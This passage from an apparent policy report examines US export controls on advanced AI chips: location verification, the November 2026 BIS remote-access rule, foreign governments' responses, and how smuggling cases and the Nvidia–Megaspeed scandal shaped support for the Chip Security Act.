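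This approach depends on companies' willingness to find problems that could cost them sales. Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, shows how it can fail. McGuire, citing New York Times reporting, writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singaporean company. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Sellers shipped the chips without a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper, so BIS had no license to which it could attach conditions.

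If Megaspeed's real parent was Chinese, the sales needed a license even then. Since November 17, 2023, BIS has required a license for sales to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever they are. Some exporters later asked whether the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had suspended this requirement. BIS said it hadn't in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31. It also said legitimate data center operators could, until further notice, keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

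A location check would have only partly solved this problem, because a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company could pass every check with chips it was never allowed to buy.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the rule published on November 19, 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of buying them. It refers to "SI semiconductors" because the government now uses "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents.

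Under the rule, anyone exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center anywhere outside the United States that supplies a significant amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS decides applications case by case. Renting chips for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, doesn't trigger the requirement.

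The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Data centers that share work as a single system count together toward the limit, so an operator can't stay below it by dividing a Chinese customer's chips between two linked buildings.

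The rule also applies to chips after delivery. If a data center in Thailand bought its chips for local customers and later rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the operator would need a license for the change of use. Operators that were already supplying such customers have 90 days from November 19, 2026, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, they may face restrictions on future chip purchases.

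The rule also requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this license requirement if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

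BIS regulated transactions partly because of how it had interpreted its own powers. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to its export regulations. The new rule largely avoids the question of whether renting out a chip is an export by controlling the chip itself, which someone has to ship to the data center or switch to a new use there.

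A location feature couldn't have served the rule's main aim because it wouldn't reveal remote rentals. To detect those electronically, BIS would have needed a far more intrusive feature that reported who was using the chip or what it was computing. It was simpler to make data centers responsible for knowing their customers.

The legal basis may still be weaker than for physical shipments. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data center deals "significant but contestable". Congress could remove much of this doubt by authorizing the rule in a statute, as Nvidia asked it to do in the announcement Martin covered.

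### Easier licenses for chips with verified locations

BIS could use the five-country requirement to encourage companies to add chip features. It could keep the requirement for Malaysia but exempt chips that pass regular timing checks, or promise faster decisions to applicants whose chips pass. A company could decline and apply in the ordinary way, so this wouldn't strictly be a mandate. But if ordinary applications took months, few sellers would want to decline.

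BIS has offered similar rewards before, through a program for approving foreign data centers in advance. It created the program in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). According to BIS, the January 2025 version, since abandoned, would also have given an approved company its own allocation of computing power instead of counting the company's use against its host country's allocation.

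The November rule weakened this kind of incentive in two ways. It ended the worldwide license requirement, so BIS has nothing to waive for most buyers in countries such as Germany. It also exempted American companies in the five new countries based on their headquarters and some reporting, so Microsoft doesn't need to verify a chip's location to get an exemption there. Foreign neoclouds have much more reason to verify locations in exchange for an exemption, and they are also a more likely source of diversion.

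License conditions would be the easiest place to start. An exporter could promise in its application that the customer would run Fleet Intelligence, and BIS could make that promise a binding condition of the license.

There is no public evidence that BIS has issued such a license. BIS doesn't normally publish individual licenses, so it may have required location checks without announcing them. According to the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the independent tests BIS required for H200 sales to China were meant to confirm the chips' performance, not their later location.

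### Capacity to write and run a standard

BIS has a small budget for the number of chips it has to track. The increase that Mike Flynn of ITI endorsed in June 2026 implies a current budget of roughly $240 million, which covers all of BIS's work, from missile parts to encryption. A single large AI data center can cost many times as much. In 2025 Transformer described the agency's resources as "extremely constrained" and said this had made stopping chip smuggling "almost impossible".

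The November rule will add to BIS's workload by requiring it to review applications for five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and to judge what data center operators tell it about their customers. BIS has good reason to want automated checks, which could help its small staff decide which sites to inspect first.

But automated checks would also create work. Suppose BIS required daily checks on a million chips and 1 percent failed to respond on an ordinary day because of repairs, network faults or idle machines. That would produce 10,000 alerts a day, nearly all of them false alarms. BIS could wait until a chip had missed two weeks of checks, which would remove most false alarms but also give a smuggler two weeks to move the chip.

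A standard would have to specify many details like this before companies could comply, including how quickly a chip must reply, who runs the servers, how offline sites prove their location, and how testers try to cheat the system before BIS approves it. A lax rule on any of these would give smugglers a way around the check, while a very strict one could block honest sales. Engineers who can make those judgments are expensive, and chip companies want to hire them too. BIS could get help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology or approve outside testers, but it would still have to decide how much error to accept.

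BIS (2026) said in its press release that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The release didn't explain why other agencies wrote this one. BIS might have been short of staff, but it could equally be that the White House didn't trust the Commerce Department with the job. Either way, the decision to require a chip feature may not rest with BIS.

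### Why BIS has not imposed a feature

BIS doesn't appear to have published a reason for not requiring chip features. Its documents show that in 2023 it had no design it considered hard to defeat and didn't know what one would cost. Since July 2025, the administration's stated policy has been to explore location verification, not to require it.

The rest is inference. Technical uncertainty probably mattered most under Biden. His administration was willing to regulate chip exports worldwide and had 15 months after requesting ideas, but it only went as far as accepting timing checks as one option for approved data centers. Technical uncertainty is a weaker reason not to act now that researchers have demonstrated timing checks on H100 chips and Nvidia is requiring its own software for foreign neoclouds. BIS could at least test them through conditions on a few licenses in Malaysia or Singapore.

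Under Trump, the White House's wish to keep control over chip deals is a more likely explanation than limited staff. A staff shortage would make a requirement harder to run, but it didn't stop the administration from issuing a complicated rule on remote access. That rule took effect within four days of its release, before the public could comment. Officials could have used the same procedure to require location checks for the five new countries, but they chose licenses and customer checks instead.

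## How have China and other foreign buyers responded?

A location requirement from Congress or BIS would work only if foreign companies still bought the chips and foreign governments allowed the checks on their territory. China objected before any such requirement existed. Singapore and Malaysia, two common stops on smuggling routes, have been more cooperative, but they have offered inspections and legal compliance rather than features in chips.

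### China's summons of Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" (hidden ways to access or control a device) in its H20 chip. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales only about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

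China's cyberspace regulator cited American proposals as a reason for its concern. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions. The full announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), added that American AI experts had said Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature.

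Representative Bill Foster had made a similar claim that May about tracking chips, but not about shutting them down. The regulator didn't invent the idea of disabling chips, though, because the original House bill did not rule it out.

Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned more broadly that foreign manufacturers might hide backdoors in chips. It suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems for sensitive positions.

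A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was a bigger threat to Nvidia. In 2023 the regulator reviewed Micron, an American memory-chip maker, for about seven weeks and ruled that it had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to drop Micron, and companies that could still buy from it became cautious about doing so.

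### From discouraging purchases to rationing them

By mid-August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Beijing also held back purchases of the better H200 after Trump agreed to allow its sale. Washington had approved large sales by May 2026. In July, however, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

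Chinese officials began to relent that month. They told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they said how many they needed and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The total was expected to be under 200,000, which *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) described as less than half of what Chinese companies had requested. In August ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 each, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026).

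Beijing also criticized the American bills in July 2026, after news that the Senate's defense package would include the Chip Security Act and its two companions. Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang objected to "inserting negative content about China" into the legislation and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. Liu did not mention backdoors or location checks in the remarks that Chow quoted.

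China responded similarly to the November BIS rule on remote access. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Both complaints would apply to almost any American export control. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

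### Fear of hidden controls or industrial policy?

Beijing has cited cybersecurity fears about American chips, and it has also long aimed to build up its own chip industry. These motives would lead to different policies. If officials mainly feared hidden controls, they would keep Nvidia chips out of sensitive work and probably become stricter as an American tracking law came closer. If they mainly wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, they would ration imports according to how badly companies needed them.

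China's conduct in 2026 fits industrial policy better than concern about backdoors. Chinese officials loosened the H200 restrictions in the same month that the Chip Security Act entered the Senate package. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that applicants also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, a requirement that concerns domestic supply rather than backdoors. Analysts told Feng that the limited purchases would ease a shortage of computing power for training while Chinese chipmakers improved their products. China's cyberspace regulator does not appear to have announced finding a backdoor in the H20.

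Diplomacy and pride probably played a part too. US officials had said publicly that the H20 wasn't advanced and suggested that selling it would slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reported that Chinese skepticism about the chip then rose sharply. Beijing had also opened a security review of Micron two years before the tracking bills, so it didn't need a tracking proposal to open a security case against an American chipmaker.

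Security concerns help explain why the 2025 guidance was strictest for government work, and a mandate would give those concerns a stronger basis. If Commerce applied the requirement to H200s sold legally to Tencent, for example, a Chinese data center might have to respond to an American server or admit American auditors, and Beijing would have good reason to refuse both.

Industrial policy seems to explain how many chips Beijing lets in, while security concerns better explain where it least wants them used. The tracking proposals gave the regulator a useful argument in 2025, but withdrawing them probably wouldn't have opened the Chinese market.

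### Singapore's offer of inspections

When BIS imposed its license requirement on five countries in November 2026, Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US authorities (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, wanted "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, 2026).

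Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a more specific offer on November 24, saying Singapore was willing to facilitate US government checks if Washington had concerns about how chips were being used, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). He added that it was not Singapore's role to enforce other countries' export controls, but that the government would ensure businesses complied with them.

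Wong's offer is more useful for audits than for timing checks, because an American inspector needs the host government's consent to visit a data center, while a timing check mainly needs the operator's cooperation. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act allows both methods, so Singapore could help the United States enforce a mandate without endorsing a feature in the chips.

The US and Singapore would also have to work together when a check found something wrong, and they haven't always done so. Ng reported that Singapore's home affairs ministry had complained of getting little help with its investigations from the US Justice Department and FBI, despite repeated requests. The ministry singled out a case involving Super Micro.

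On December 1, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation. He said that Washington wanted the country to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" and that trustworthy entities would keep their access to American technology. In the remarks AsiaOne reported, he did not say what a company would have to do to qualify as trustworthy.

### Malaysia's permits and its Chinese customers

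In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring permits to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. The rule gives Malaysian officials a legal basis to stop shipments to China, but smugglers who relabel the chips won't apply for a permit.

After the November BIS rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data center operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington formally communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). With help from customs, officials would also review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy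 minister*, 2026).

Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (around $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. Mustaffa wrote that the BIS rule could threaten projects that depend on Chinese AI companies. Location checks alone would not threaten those projects.

On December 1 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that US companies export chips produced there only to the United States. But he rejected any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

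Anwar was talking about chips made in Malaysia, while the BIS rule covers advanced chips entering the country, so his remarks were not an agreement to monitor imported chips. They do suggest that Malaysia might accept a location requirement for American chips but would reject a demand to exclude Chinese investors.

The November rule also covers Indonesia and Thailand. Buyers there now have a similar reason to accept monitoring if it would help them get a license.

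### The Gulf, India and Europe

Gulf buyers accepted American conditions earlier because they needed licenses earlier. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations as part of the security arrangements for a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft. Reporting requirements did not deter G42 or Saudi Arabia's Humain from seeking approval for advanced chips in 2025, though the public terms do not mention location checks.

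India has less reason to make such a bargain. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped its chip imports, but India is not among the five countries in the November rule. In a joint statement in February 2026, India and the United States said they would significantly increase trade in graphics processors and other data center goods. An Indian company that can already buy chips without a license would gain little from offering to have them monitored.

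Most European buyers don't need a license either, and European governments worry more broadly about depending on American technology. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him in 2025, although Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court. Cases like this make Europeans worry that Washington could use American companies' products against them. Even a timing check, which can't switch off a chip, would add another American system to European data centers.

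Even so, the European Union has been willing to discuss security conditions. In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States said it would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place. This exchange is close to what supporters of a mandate promise, but the statement was not a binding order, and it left the security requirements undefined, so it doesn't show that Europe would accept built-in location checks.

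### Would monitoring cost sales or win them?

Foreign objections have become evidence in the American debate, sometimes circularly. US lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips, and the Chinese regulator cited the proposal when it summoned Nvidia. CSIS then cited the summons as an early example of how embedded security features can provoke "diplomatic and commercial backlash". The example shows that talk of tracking can cause trouble for a company before any feature exists, but not that customers themselves would have refused the chips, since Chinese companies asked for more than twice as many H200s as their government was expected to allow.

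Lost sales in China also differ from lost sales elsewhere, because one of the mandate's purposes is to keep advanced chips out of China. If Chinese buyers refuse the chips, lawmakers who want fewer sales there, such as Banks, may see that as a benefit.

None of these cases elsewhere involves a buyer canceling an order because of location verification. The Gulf deals suggest that buyers would accept it, but buyers there had few other ways to get advanced chips. Voluntary use of Nvidia's monitoring software is weak evidence of how customers would react to a compulsory check. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds is a better test, but the company announced it only on November 30, 2026.

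A shortage of chips could also hide the effect. Suppose customers order 1.2 million chips and Nvidia can make only 1 million. If monitoring drove away buyers of 100,000 chips, Nvidia would still sell all 1 million that year. It would begin to lose sales only when supply caught up or a competitor offered a good alternative. Chipmakers may therefore be right about the long-term risk even if current sales show no harm.

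There is a little more evidence for supporters' claim that verification would get buyers better access, but it is indirect. G42 and Humain accepted reporting requirements and got approvals, and the European statement linked security requirements to easier exports. The effect of location verification can't be separated from that of diplomacy, investment and other safeguards in either case.

Southeast Asia's experience suggests that cooperation may not be enough to avoid US restrictions. Malaysia introduced its permit rule more than a year before BIS imposed the new license requirement on the country. BIS then exempted American-owned companies rather than chips with verified locations. Wong offered inspections after that requirement was imposed, so Washington could still reward the offer. Supporters would have much better evidence than Helberg's general promise if Singaporean companies with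 verified chips got licenses faster than those without.

### Why allied governments matter

Buyers could avoid an American monitoring requirement by choosing a foreign supplier, if one had comparable chips. If allied governments imposed the same requirement on their own chip designers, those designers could no longer attract buyers by offering chips without tracking.

The United States could try to use a foreign direct product rule to impose the requirement on foreign designers, but enforcing it would be harder without allied help. German officials could refuse to let an American inspector into a data center in Frankfurt, and European privacy law could limit what the data center's operator reports to the US government.

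Allies would probably want something in return, such as a say in who runs the timing servers or access to the results for their own territory. A shared system might also ease fears of American control, because no single government would hold all the information. The companion MATCH Act, by contrast, gives allies a deadline to align their controls on chipmaking equipment.

If allies refused to require tracking, the mandate could weaken in the United States too. Should European or Israeli chips without tracking begin to win customers, Nvidia would have a much stronger case that the requirement unduly burdens American competitiveness, one of the findings Commerce needs for a waiver. An agreement among allies would weaken that case but would not cover Huawei, which could still offer buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf chips without American monitoring.

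## Which events moved support, and by how much?

The Chip Security Act had most of its measurable support before the Nvidia scandal of November 2026. Smuggling cases had already made the problem easier to explain, and the Senate had put the bill in its defense package in July. The scandal probably mattered most at the end, when the bill still needed approval from a few people who hadn't publicly committed.

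### How events can change policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a new policy becomes possible when officials see a condition as a problem at the same time as specialists have a workable proposal ready and political conditions are favorable. He called such a moment a policy window. Some windows open on a schedule, as when a program comes up for renewal, and others open without warning. They tend to close quickly, so advocates do best if they have worked out their proposal beforehand.

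Kingdon also wrote about focusing events, the crises and disasters that draw attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm or suggests that worse could follow. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and the public learns of the event at about the same time as policymakers. One of his cases is the oil spill from the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade before the accident, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

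Chip smuggling fits this definition poorly. Unlike an oil spill, it causes no visible damage, and Congress usually learns about a shipment from an indictment or a newspaper, often a year or more after the chips have gone. Kingdon's account of how events matter is closer to what happened with chips. He noted that an event rarely brings an issue to prominence by itself, and more often strengthens a belief that people already hold or adds to a series of similar events.

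The table compares signs of support before and after the main events. A change in support after an event is only weak evidence that the event caused it, especially in November 2026, when several events happened within three weeks.

| Date | Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model | Researchers had proposed location checks, but there was no Chip Security Act | Cotton and Huizenga introduce the act in May |
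| August to December 2025 | Prosecutors bring smuggling cases in California, Florida and Texas | The Senate bill had started with one sponsor | Congress leaves chip measures out of the defense bill; the Senate bill has nine sponsors by mid-March 2026 |
| March 19, 2026 | Prosecutors charge a Super Micro co-founder | No committee had voted on the act | A House committee approves it 42–0 a week later |
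| September 2026 | Xi Jinping visits Washington | The act had been in the Senate's defense package since July | It stays there, but the Senate puts off the defense bill until after the elections |
| November 3, 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Republicans chair every committee | Democrats prepare to take over in January |
| November 10 to 23, 2026 | Reports on Megaspeed appear; Huang resigns and returns | Nvidia's monitoring software is optional | Nvidia requires it for foreign neoclouds on November 30 |
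| December 1 to 3, 2026 | House and Senate members question Huang | Tim Scott had not publicly backed the chip bills | Scott signals support, and his committee authorizes a subpoena of Lutnick |

### DeepSeek and the first bills

R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed about as well on many reasoning tests as OpenAI's best public model. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Lawmakers wanted to know which chips DeepSeek had used. The company had reported training the model on which R1 was built on 2,048 H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China and could legally sell there until October 2023. In April 2025 the House select committee on China alleged that DeepSeek also relied on restricted Nvidia chips.

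The first Chip Security bills followed in May. Cotton was the only sponsor named in U.S. Congress' *S. 1705* (2025), while Huizenga's House bill had seven cosponsors and, including him, four backers from each party. In a release from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Huizenga called for safeguards to prevent people from evading export controls.

DeepSeek's release of R1 probably led lawmakers to introduce the bills sooner, but CNAS had already recommended country-level location verification in December 2024, the month before R1 came out. R1 also gave an argument to people who doubt that export controls work. If DeepSeek told the truth about its chips, it built a strong model with hardware that the United States had once allowed it to buy.

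### The smuggling prosecutions

Criminal cases gave lawmakers concrete examples of alleged chip smuggling. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in California charged two Chinese nationals with exporting AI chips to China through third countries. In November, prosecutors in Florida charged four people in another scheme, which allegedly used a company that falsely presented itself as a real-estate business. On December 8, prosecutors in Texas announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, in which one defendant had already pleaded guilty.

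These cases did not get a chip measure into that year's defense bill. On the same day as the Texas case, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final bill that week. The defendants were little known and the quantities were small compared with estimates of total smuggling, so a White House that wanted more chip sales could treat the cases as a law enforcement matter.

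Cotton's bill still gained cosponsors. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, listed five Republicans and three Democrats on a page saved in mid-March 2026. All eight had joined before the Super Micro indictment, and some may have joined before the 2025 prosecutions too.

### The Super Micro case

The March 2026 case was much larger and involved a well-known American company. Prosecutors accused a co-founder of Super Micro and two other people of diverting servers with Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme, and the defendants set out dummy servers to fool inspectors. These are allegations, and the indictment did not charge Super Micro.

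The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after the Super Micro indictment, which Bloomberg Government reported had given the effort new urgency. The committee had already approved the stricter AI Overwatch Act 42–2 in January, when no comparable case was in the news. If that vote is a fair baseline, the indictment could have added at most two votes in the committee, and any gain may have come from the Chip Security Act's milder text instead.

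The case may have affected the schedule more. A member who might have asked for another study in February would have found that harder to justify the week after the indictment. The case probably didn't shape the bill's main provisions, because House drafters had written the options for audits, company certifications and timing checks the previous July.

If prosecutors are right about the dummy servers, the case should also influence which safeguards the Commerce Department chooses. An inspector who counts machines in a warehouse could count fakes. A timing check would be harder to fool with dummy servers, because each chip has to sign its reply with its own key. Inspectors would need a similar test, such as switching on a random sample of servers and checking the chips inside.

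### The Senate moved before the scandal

News broke in July 2026 that the Senate's defense package would include the Chip Security Act. This was almost four months after the Super Micro indictment and four months before the reports about Megaspeed. Chow described the attempt to put three chip measures into the defense bill as an escalation of the technology rivalry with China. No single event seems to explain the timing. The annual defense bill was due, which is one of Kingdon's scheduled policy windows, and supporters were prepared for it.

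The coalition that wrote to Congress in June listed limits on sales as its first request because existing controls had "been weakened over the past year", according to FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026). Trump's approvals of chip sales had therefore become a reason to legislate, along with smuggling. In the accompanying press release, FDD Action's head of government relations, Alexandria Paolozzi Moore, listed four ways China was trying to catch up: smuggling, remote access to chips, copying the abilities of American models, and making chips at home.

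Roll Call reported that by September, Senate Armed Services chair Roger Wicker had agreed to include Cotton's bill in the package. Industry groups led by ITI wrote to congressional leaders on September 3 asking them to keep the bill out. Among major AI companies, Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's lobbying.

The defense bill stalled until after the elections, so the political setting for the final negotiations was very different from when the Senate chose the chip measures. If the Senate had finished in the summer, Nvidia's scandal would have come too late to affect the chip measures.

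### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

On November 10, 2026, The New York Times published an investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company, and Alice Huang, who used to run it. US investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted top-end chips to China, and officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia chief Jensen Huang admits he had an affair with her. He says he learned of the possible intelligence link only from the newspaper and does not believe it. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing, and Beijing has called the spying allegations baseless, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

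Jensen Huang resigned on November 12. The next day, the Senate Banking Committee asked him and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify in December or face subpoenas (Pringle (2026), in *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*). Nvidia's board brought him back on November 23, under pressure from Trump and with the company's shares falling.

Huang told senators that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff look inside some boxes during a site visit. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. But McGuire notes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. That helps the case for a legal requirement, because it suggests that a supplier's private blacklist does little when resellers can ignore it.

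Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of lying when he said there was no evidence of diversion. Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also denied giving Alice Huang confidential information. Elsewhere in the government's inquiries, Nvidia received subpoenas as a witness rather than as the focus of criminal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

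House members questioned Huang in private for about 12 hours on December 1, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026) reports that, according to lawmakers, Huang said Teter was responsible for export compliance, but Teter denied being in charge of it. The contradiction weakened Nvidia's argument that Congress could leave monitoring to the company. McGuire said the affair was at least "a massive compliance failure."

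The hearings did not establish how many chips had reached China. McGuire considered this the most important question and wrote that Huang's answers about shipments to Megaspeed were evasive. A record of verified chip locations would have helped answer it, though the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce decide whether to keep one.

### How much did the scandal change?

The best comparison for the Chip Security Act and its two companions is the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators dropped in 2025 amid similar opposition. In 2026 House and Senate leaders agreed to keep all three, and Scott gave his support on the day of Huang's public hearing. Political Wire, quoting Politico, called Scott's support "a significant endorsement".

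The scandal is a plausible reason for the different result. It made Nvidia's lobbying less persuasive, and it gave Scott a strong reason not to be seen protecting the company. Scott told Huang at the hearing that he could join "the clean-up crew or the cover-up crew", and blocking the chip bills that same week would have been awkward.

Other differences could also explain the outcome. The 2026 bills had a House committee's approval and softer terms than their original versions, and Democrats had just won the midterms. A committee chair may hold back approval until the last days of negotiation to get better terms, so Scott's earlier silence doesn't prove he was opposed.

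Claims that support surged in Congress are harder to check, because neither chamber had held a vote that would test the veto-proof majority Talking Points Memo thought possible. Senators also had little reason to cosponsor Cotton's bill once it was in the defense package, so the number of cosponsors would be a poor measure of support after July. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He had no comparable published estimate from before the scandal, so this one doesn't show how much the odds had changed.

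Company conduct changed more visibly. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds less than three weeks after the Times investigation, and on December 3 Huang publicly acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. The new BIS licensing rule came out in the same period and could account for part of these changes. The rule was long and technical, so officials had probably begun writing it before the scandal, though they may have released it sooner because of the pressure.

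Organized opposition continued. On November 17, five days after Huang resigned, Tiahrt was still asking Congress to pass a defense bill without chip provisions. AP reported that Nvidia's shares fell 2.5 percent the day before Huang's hearing on worries that his testimony would increase support for oversight, so investors apparently thought the issue was still undecided.

Public opinion seems to have moved very little. In June 2026, 64 percent of likely voters said the government should restrict advanced chip sales when national security requires it, and 25 percent preferred to maximize exports, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). In the Reagan Institute survey published in December, 64 percent said chip trade policy should prioritize keeping China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI, while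 24 percent preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad, according to IANS. The questions differ, and some of the December survey's interviews may predate the scandal. Still, most voters already preferred restrictions in June, so the scandal had limited room to persuade more of them. It may have made them care more about the subject, but neither result measures that.

### The midterms and the Lutnick subpoena

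The midterm elections of November 3 made delay less useful to opponents of the Chip Security Act. Before the elections, they could hope to keep the act out of the defense bill and let it expire in January. Afterwards, letting it expire would mean facing a new version in a Democratic Congress, with Elizabeth Warren likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee. On November 24, Republican senator Kevin Cramer was already referring to "Chairman Elizabeth Warren", and he predicted that the committee would keep pressing Nvidia.

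Chipmakers might therefore prefer the June 2026 text, with its audits and company attestations, to whatever Warren would write. Supporters could hold out for a tougher bill in 2027, but they would give up an agreement that leaders have already made, and Trump could still veto the later bill. Both sides have more reason to make a deal in December than to wait. The elections did not clearly settle anything about chip tracking, and the scandal followed them by only a week, so it is impossible to measure their effects separately.

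The subpoena shows more about the Senate's patience with the Commerce Department than about its support for a mandate. Scott raised the idea after Lutnick withdrew from an appearance, according to ABC News' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). The White House then said Lutnick would testify. At the end of the December 3 hearing, Republican senator Thom Tillis still moved to authorize a subpoena, and the committee agreed by voice vote, CBS News reported. Tillis said Lutnick's wavering had led to "two more holds", meaning senators would delay two more nominees for Commerce jobs.

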